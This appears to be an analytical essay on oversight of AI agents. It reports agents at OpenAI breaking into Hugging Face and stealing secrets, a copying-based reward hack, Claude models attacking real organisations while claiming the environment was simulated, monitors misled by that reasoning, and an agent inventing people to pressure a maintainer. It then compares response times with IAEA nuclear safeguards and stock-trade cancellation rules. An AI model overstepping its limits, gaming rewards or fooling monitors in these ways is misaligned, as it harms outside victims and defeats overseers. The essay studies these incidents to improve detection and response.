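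Response was also slow on the day of the last alert. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping runs on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account nearly 13 hours after the alert. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of research models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

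OpenAI then searched the records of millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased during the training of the model mainly responsible. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead. The copy earned a reward, so training strengthened the habit. Investigators can use logs to find out where such a habit came from, but only after the model has learned it.

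The review also gives some guidance on which logs to read first. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company that can read only some of its transcripts could start with those of agents working on tasks that no model has solved.

Even this search was incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site. OpenAI told ITPro that its review was continuing and that it was dealing first with the cases that had harmed others most severely.

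### Six days, 1,300 transcripts and $400,000

The METR and Redwood Research investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had the roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, where they counted over 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens, and about 160 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

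Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used roughly $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free, or about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

These AI reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to check, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

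Other errors were more ordinary. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand, but the agents wrote in their own jargon, and the AI reviewers' reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

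A second copy of a model is a weak check on the first because both have the same blind spots. The investigators also relied on a model that had taken part in the attack, since about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule this out and doubted that they would have noticed.

The investigators also had to find out whether they had the right transcripts. On the first two visits they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 from agents that had used the message board. To check the transcripts' coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had originally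 invited them for two days, but the visits took six. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, nearly all about the agents. It excluded the notes from May, the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July, the quality of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning.

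One critic, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators. He told the newspaper that the investigation had covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' break-in at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected the argument about trade secrets. She said that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also have secrets, yet outsiders still get access to those systems.

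METR has a reasonable defence. It took no payment apart from the credits, and it had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text points out. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they said their data was incomplete. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, which influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

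This is convincing about the agents' behaviour, since the investigators could read the transcripts themselves. It doesn't explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June. That decision did more than any gap in the logs to allow what followed, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's search, and the case it missed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led its competitor Anthropic to search its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

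The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it had reached by publication had not noticed the incidents. The evidence had been in the logs for up to three months before staff found it, which took them no more than two days once they decided to look.

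In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its earlier search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the test prevented this. The search, which used an AI agent to help find runs with possible internet access, had overlooked a set of them. Staff found these in August, about seven months after the incident, while collecting transcripts to send to METR for an independent review.

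Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People could not have done this search. At five minutes each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have taken one person more than 380 years of full-time work. Claude could not have read them as closely as METR's AI reviewers read theirs either, because at $300 each it would have cost about $2.8 billion. Most were presumably much shorter than METR's and would have cost less to read, but a search on this scale still has to be fairly shallow.

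The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 60 per cent of such incidents would have a 13 per cent chance of finding all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The test was easier if the people who designed the scan had those incidents in mind. A search that starts from signs of internet access may also miss misconduct that leaves no such signs, for example inside a company's own network.

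Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses some of the objections to the terms OpenAI set. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both sides agree, and covers transcripts from outside the incident periods. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### What a model writes and what it believes

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It stated that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, as Claude had written in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew this, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

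In the run that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 outside systems. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. It held to that conclusion through more than a thousand further actions.

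The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could tell the difference by showing separate copies of it the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly said so for only 1 per cent. It could recognise the evidence, but during the task it interpreted the same evidence in a way that let it continue.

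The researchers also restarted the model from points in the original transcript near its decision to publish the package, after changing what it had just seen. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before.

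Telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders also helped if they were recent. When the model had just read a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns, but when it had taken three more steps since the message, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

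This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The reruns also have weaknesses, because another model made up the outside systems' responses and the misconduct already in the transcript may have encouraged more. Anthropic's researchers still trust written reasoning more than these newer methods because they have more experience interpreting it.

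A second claim from July also looks weaker now. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When the researchers reran that model from the same transcript, it usually went on attacking. A transcript records a single run, which may be unusual. To learn what a model tends to do, investigators have to rerun it from the same point, which they can do only if the log contains all the input the model had received by then. This is a good reason to record full inputs as well as actions.

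Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One kind, which reads transcripts after the run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught two of them. It would have missed the third, the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic says its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behaviour.

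METR's AI reviewers had the same weakness, so it is probably not limited to one monitor. It might help to have one reviewer judge the actions and results without seeing the reasoning, while another reads the reasoning for signs of intent. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result in isolation were much harder to fool than the one that had reasoned its way to a conclusion. But that experiment tested whether a model can recognise a real system, and recognising misconduct may be harder.

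### An hour in London, 84 days in Australia

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded to its own incident far faster than OpenAI had. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and saw that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

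AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs, and attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent invented several people and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

The hour is AISI's response time after the alert. Detection took longer, up to three days from the start of the misconduct on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, and AISI was not monitoring the agents themselves in real time. AISI says real-time monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now adding some.

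AISI had an easier job than OpenAI because it had 122 runs to stop instead of tens of thousands of agents, and because its staff quickly found an act that was plainly wrong. But they also stopped everything before they knew how far the problem went, which OpenAI's responders had not done on 27 June.

Another incident shows how long the people affected may have to wait to be told. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened files that were not public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this happened on 18 June, and Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme, heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The article does not say when OpenAI discovered the access, so the delay could have been in finding it, reporting it, or both. Either way, the agency could not check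 what the agent had seen until somebody told it about the access.

Long delays before disclosure may be common. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24 per cent of the incidents came with a full account of the cause, and 12 per cent with the exact model and version.

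A vendor has an interest in making this problem look large, but the true delay could also be longer. The ledger leaves out undisclosed incidents, just as dwell-time figures leave out undetected intruders. The measured delay also depends on which action counts as the first. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident 10 days after the break-in began, but 70 days after an agent left the note of 12 May.

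### OpenAI's 30-minute goal

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

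The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, it would stop unless somebody could show that the alert was false. OpenAI will lose some research time as a result. If monitors raise 50 severe alerts a day and staff fail to clear five of them within half an hour, they will have to interrupt five pieces of work daily, most of them probably harmless. Staff under pressure to keep experiments running may then start to call alerts false when they are unsure.

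According to OpenAI, its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. An hour from alert to pause would also be short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed inside Hugging Face. But that hour starts only once a monitor has flagged something, and a monitor would have raised no alert if it had treated Mythos 5's claims as true.

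## How early must detection come? The test used in nuclear safeguards

OpenAI's new rule allows up to an hour between a monitor's alert and a pause. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long an agent needs to do something irreversible. Nuclear inspectors have made a similar comparison since the 1970s. They decide how often to check a country's nuclear material by estimating how long the country would need to turn it into parts for a bomb.

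The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for the IAEA's agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Paragraph 28 defines the objective as "timely detection" if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The inspectors do not guard uranium or plutonium, and they cannot stop a government from removing material from its own stores.

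### Accounts, seals and cameras

Inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. Each country reports what its plants hold, receive and ship, and the IAEA keeps a parallel set of accounts. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, the books will show 510 kg. If a physical count then finds only 507 kg, the 3 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for".

Nobody can measure plutonium in tanks and pipes exactly, so a government could hide a diversion within the measurement error. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the example of a small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. About 1 per cent of the fuel is plutonium, or 800 kg, and the plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent of that, or 4 to 8 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Cochran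 estimates that a government could divert that much from a plant ten times as large in about a month without detection.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and electronic seals also log each opening. Combined with the counts, seals and cameras give inspectors what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, unbroken evidence that the material they measured is still there. A broken seal does not prove a diversion, because someone may have broken it by accident. To find out, inspectors measure the material again, which takes time.

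### How much material, and how fast

The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent of it. For low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

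Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the country already has the workshops, has practised with dummy parts, and has built and tested everything except the nuclear core. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

The table compares these conversion times with the IAEA's timeliness goals, its targets for how soon it should detect a diversion. The goals come from the 2001 edition of its glossary. The last column assumes detection takes as long as the goal allows, and counts a month as 30 days.

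| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Detection comes after conversion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 20–23 days |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 9–23 days |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 0–2 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 0–9 months |

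If a country moved as fast as the IAEA assumes it could, inspectors who barely met the detection goal for metal would find the diversion about three weeks after the country finished the weapon parts. Even in the slowest cases, they would find it just as the country finished.

### The timeliness rule

Let D be the detection time, R the response time and H the time from the act to irreversible harm. Someone discovers the act at time D and stops it at time D + R. Detection after the fact can therefore prevent the harm only if

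D + R < H, or equivalently D < H − R.

If the response takes at least as long as the harm (R ≥ H), even instant detection is too late. For harm that builds up gradually, as when a spy reads a mailbox, the rule applies to each part separately.

For a monthly inspection, D depends on who chooses the timing. A government that knows the schedule can divert material the day after the inspectors leave, so D is about 30 days. Unannounced visits remove this advantage. Suppose visits come at random, on average every T days, and always reveal a diversion. The chance that one comes in time is then

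1 − e^(−(H − R)/T).

With T = 30 days, H = 10 days and an immediate response, the chance is 28 per cent, compared with zero for the predictable schedule. If the response takes five days, the chance falls to 15 per cent. Random timing helps, but monthly visits would still usually fail to prevent something that takes ten days.

### Why the IAEA accepts a month

According to *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, a 1980 article in the IAEA's bulletin, an advisory group of safeguards experts had recommended that detection time should match conversion time "in order of magnitude", and the IAEA used the figures as guidelines. By that standard, 30 days is close enough to ten days.

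Frequent physical counts would seriously hamper production at some plants, and the 1972 document requires the IAEA to avoid undue interference. The article's solution is to estimate the amount of material in the plant between full counts. Seals and cameras may also reveal a diversion before the next count. The month is therefore a target for the longest acceptable delay in detection, and inspectors may detect a diversion sooner.

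A third reason is that the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. A government that has not built its workshops or tested the rest of its bomb would take much longer than ten days. This is a fair point about most countries, but the IAEA's definition already takes it into account. According to the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly equal conversion time where the IAEA has to assume that a country has made all these preparations. The glossary allows longer detection goals for countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

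The ten-day estimate seems realistic. Cochran checked it against the Hiroshima bomb. He worked out from production and shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. He calls the one-month goal "puzzling". He adds that the IAEA lacks the resources to inspect as often as its goals require, and that member countries resist such frequent visits.

He also thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about an eighth of their current size. If he is right, a government could make a bomb from an amount that is harder for inspectors to distinguish from measurement error.

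### Warning without time to act

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, and Victor Gilinsky, a physicist who served on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, made the more basic criticism that a warning is not a safeguard unless it leaves time to act. In terms of the rule, the IAEA compares D with H and leaves out R.

R could be long. Inspectors have to rule out innocent explanations, the director general reports to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the Board may report to the UN Security Council, whose members then have to agree on what to do. Cochran thinks ten days, or even a month, would not be enough for the reports, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. If the whole response takes three months, and low-enriched uranium needs a year to convert, detection within nine months would be soon enough. For metal, no inspection schedule would work, so the only remedy is to keep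 the material in a form that takes longer to use or keep it out of the country.

One reply is that safeguards can deter a government even if they couldn't stop it from building a bomb. A 28 per cent chance of discovery before the bomb is ready may be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that nobody can really quantify this effect. Deterrence also depends on a sanction that still works after the bomb exists, and a government with a bomb is harder to punish, as are the leaders of a coup once they have taken power.

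Another reply is that inspectors can look for earlier steps. A country that wants to convert metal in ten days must first build workshops and test components, perhaps over years. The 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available to detect "a step in an acquisition path", meaning any step by which a country could obtain material for a bomb. This is probably the best answer to Wohlstetter and Gilinsky, because it counts time from a much earlier point. But the preparations may leave no trace in the accounts. Cochran cites a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory of a small, crude plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Builders could have it running in four to six months, and it would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. If a government secretly finished such a plant before diverting any fuel, the conversion time would be much shorter than the one to three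 months in the table.

Some defenders of the IAEA say critics expect the wrong thing of it. The IAEA has described itself as an "objective international auditor" that gives countries grounds to trust one another, and it expected its role as a warning system to matter in very few cases, if any. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) noted that many member countries were coming to value this assurance more than deterrence. Another article in the IAEA's bulletin reports a related complaint that the emphasis on timely detection distracts from each country's promise to accept safeguards.

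Assurance is valuable because countries that distrust their neighbours may want bombs of their own. But it still has to come quickly, because a neighbour who learns that all the plutonium metal was in place three weeks ago doesn't know whether it is there today.

The record gives the critics some support. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds "scant evidence" that the IAEA has prevented diversion in time. But a lack of detections is weak evidence that safeguards fail, because if they deter a government from trying, there is no diversion to detect. Roberts also notes that the timeliness goals spread inspectors across hundreds of low-risk plants. The IAEA now tailors its inspections to each country, which lets it concentrate on likelier problems but makes it harder to treat countries alike.

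### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). Iran has long denied wanting nuclear weapons.

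On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and later let inspectors into some undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. That November, the IAEA reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material at the affected sites. Its earlier measurements were still good evidence of what Iran had before the bombing, but they could not show where the uranium was by then. If inspectors return and find only 400 kg, they will have to work out, despite a long gap in their evidence, whether the rest is under rubble or somewhere else.

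The IAEA had even less information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The position was little better by late 2026. A second war began on 28 February, and Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again. In a report quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* (2026), the IAEA called verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" after nearly a year without access. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but could not go to the other facilities. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could not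 conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. It also could not account for 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

The IAEA's detection goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, and seventeen months had passed. If the stock is still in the compound that enrichment plants use, the estimated conversion time is one to three weeks. These figures do not show that Iran has made a bomb. The estimate assumes working facilities, and the bombing may have destroyed some of them. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had not moved, which is weaker evidence than a count.

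The IAEA noticed the loss of access immediately, so the delay since then has been in the response. Under paragraph 19 of the 1972 document, the Board can act when the IAEA cannot verify that a country has diverted nothing, even without proof of diversion. Yet Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, fifteen months after the bombing began. Two months later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

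Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Whatever Iran's other motives, a government that expects inspections to help an attacker has a reason to keep inspectors out. A harsh enough response to what a record reveals can therefore lead the party being monitored to stop the record-keeping.

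### An AI agent under the same rule

Suppose a hospital's AI agent puts patients' records in a public web folder. The hospital can close the folder, but it can't undo the leak once a stranger has downloaded the records. The times in the table are hypothetical.

| Situation | Detection (D) | Response (R) | Irreversible harm (H) | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor alerts staff, who close the folder | 30 min | 1 h | 4 h | 2 h 30 min |
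| Staff read the log the next morning | 10 h | 1 h | 4 h | 7 h too late |
| Nobody on duty has authority to close it | 30 min | 5 h | 4 h | 1 h 30 min too late |
| A stranger finds the folder sooner | 30 min | 1 h | 20 min | 1 h 10 min too late |
| Software detects and closes it automatically | 1 min | 1 min | 20 min | 18 min |

The log could be equally complete in every case. Reading it sooner would solve the problem at the hospital that waited until morning, but it would not help the one where nobody on duty has authority, because the response alone takes five hours there. OpenAI's responders took about that long to begin stopping runs on 19 July.

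Average detection times can be misleading. If the monitor detects nine incidents in ten after 30 minutes and the tenth after six hours, its average detection time is 63 minutes. Adding an hour to respond brings the average to about two hours, well under a four-hour limit, but one incident in ten still ends in a leak. An agent that wanted to avoid discovery could also act when detection is slowest, like a government that diverts material just after an inspection.

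The hospital doesn't know in advance how soon a stranger will find the folder. Similarly, IAEA inspectors don't know how far a country has prepared, so they plan for one that is ready to start. The hospital could likewise plan for a stranger whose program constantly searches for open folders. H might then be a few seconds, too short even for the automatic system in the table.

In that case the check has to come before the folder is shared. The IAEA does this for some steps that are hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of used fuel before long-term storage. An automated system compares the operator's declarations with data from the IAEA's instruments, and can notify the operator to go ahead once the two match. The hospital could similarly keep every new folder private until software had checked it for patients' records.

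## Which harms can be undone once the record reveals them?

A harm is reversible if someone can put things back more or less as they were, as when a hospital restores a deleted file from a backup. Revealing a patient's diagnosis to a stranger is irreversible, because no one can make the stranger forget it. An irreversible harm is compensable if money or a substitute can make up for what was lost, and final if nothing can.

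The same act can move from one category to the next. Harlow Joinery's bank could have recalled the £18,400 until Tuesday morning, but after that the firm could only hope that an insurer or the bank would repay the money. If the loss had bankrupted Harlow, repayment two years later would not have restored the business.

Reversal requires an exact record of how things stood before the act, or of every change since. Someone must also have the authority to change the present state, which often means taking something from whoever now holds it. The assets must still be within that authority's reach, and the reversal must happen in time (the timeliness rule applies, with H as the end of the reversal window). A log supplies only the record. Stock exchanges show how much the other conditions matter, because they keep detailed records and have explicit powers to cancel trades.

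### Cancelling a mistaken trade

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, sets out the procedure in *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. The rule covers trades in listed shares made outside the exchanges, which have similar rules.

An official first checks whether the trade is eligible for review. Trades outside normal hours, 9:30 to 16:00 in New York, are generally eligible. The official then finds the reference price, usually the last sale before the disputed trade, and calculates how far the trade's price was from it. If the difference reaches the threshold in the table, the trade is clearly erroneous.

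| Reference price or event | Threshold in normal hours, where review is allowed | Threshold at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40, and at seven in the evening a trader mistypes an order and buys at $45. FINRA can cancel the trade because the price is 12.5 per cent too high. If the same mistake had led him to pay $43, which is 7.5 per cent too much, the trade would normally stand.

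The official should normally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of trading the next day. The parties can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange.

The deadlines for cancelling trades are short because people act on their trades. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares for $35 each during a brief crash, when they are worth $100, and sells them a minute later for $60 each, making $25,000. If the exchange cancels her purchase but not her sale, she owes 1,000 shares that she doesn't have. Buying them at $100 each turns her profit into a loss of $40,000.

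A strict deadline can also leave an obvious mistake in place. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) describes how several brokerage accounts received ten times the correct number of US Bancorp preferred shares in June 2010. For three days people traded the shares at about $80 instead of about $800. The New York Stock Exchange announced on 23 July that the trades would stand because its deadline had passed. Four days later it reinterpreted its rule and said it would cancel them. FINRA's current rule lets officials treat such a series of trades as one event, but they can't cancel any trade that has reached its settlement date, when the shares and money are due to change hands.

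### Why most of Knight Capital's trades stood

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all of them at least 60 per cent away from the reference price. Someone who had sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, but a seller who had accepted $41 lost $59.

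The rules at the time let the exchanges choose a higher threshold than normal for cancelling trades. When the SEC (2010) approved tighter rules that September, it criticised the way the exchanges had arrived at 60 per cent as unclear to investors. The exchanges already had the prices, but BATS, one of the exchanges, said that settling on the percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would be cancelled.

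Explaining the crash took much longer than cancelling the trades. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes an effort to reconstruct trading in 19 billion shares. Each exchange kept its audit trail in its own format, and different brokers might know the same trader by different names. These differences didn't delay the cancellations, because the exchanges needed only the time and price of each trade.

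The possibility that exchanges will cancel trades can itself disturb a market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, traders had to consider this possibility when deciding what to do after their automated systems shut down. Four of the nine commenters on the new rules wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade rather than cancel it. That would protect someone who had already resold the shares, although she might still lose money at the corrected price.

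On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades, and almost all of them stood. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server ran old code that no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

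Knight's systems had recorded the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01, they sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code by name. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitor, but the monitor wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. Knight also had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old code there as well.

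Detection was therefore quick once trading began, but the response was slow for a fault that was costing about $10 million a minute. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight's loss was about 7 per cent of its $6.65 billion of positions, which suggests that most of its trades were much too close to normal prices to meet a 30 per cent threshold for cancellation. The 2010 rules allowed exchanges some flexibility when a system failed, but the SEC noted that this applied only to an exchange's system, not a trader's. Knight had to get rid of the shares itself, and Popper (2012) reports that the loss "severely impacted" its capital.

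Giving Knight its money back would have been hard to justify. The people who traded with it had acted in good faith at prices close to normal, and many had presumably made other trades based on those. Cancelling millions of trades would have moved the loss to them and given other brokers less reason to test their software.

American markets now rely more on preventing bad trades than on cancelling them. During normal hours, price bands prevent trades too far from recent prices, and in 2022 FINRA largely stopped reviewing trades made within the bands after the fact. FINRA suggested in the Federal Register (2022) that the bands could offer "superior protection" because they prevent potentially erroneous trades from happening. It preferred control before the act, where that was available, even though it had the power to cancel trades, good records and twelve years' experience with the revised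 rules.

### The nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had price bands too. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, as the price of nickel more than doubled to over $100,000 a tonne, its staff disabled the bands to accommodate the rise and did not alert senior managers. City AM's *FCA fines London Metal Exchange £9.2m over 2022 nickel volatility* reports that only fairly junior staff were on duty, and that they had not been trained to recognise every possible cause of a disorderly market.

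The LME suspended trading at 8:15 and cancelled every nickel trade made that day, worth about $12 billion. Unlike the American exchanges in 2010, it didn't separate trades by how far they were from a reference price. *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, by the law firm Linklaters, discusses the Court of Appeal's reasoning, which took account of the risk of a "death spiral". If traders who had bet on a lower price defaulted because they could not pay what they owed at the new one, closing their positions would push the price up further.

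Cancelling the trades took away the winning side's profits. The hedge fund Elliott put its lost profit at about $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The firms couldn't simply sue for negligence because the LME is immune from claims for damages over its work as a regulator, except under human rights law, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024). They therefore argued that the decision was unlawful and breached their property rights.

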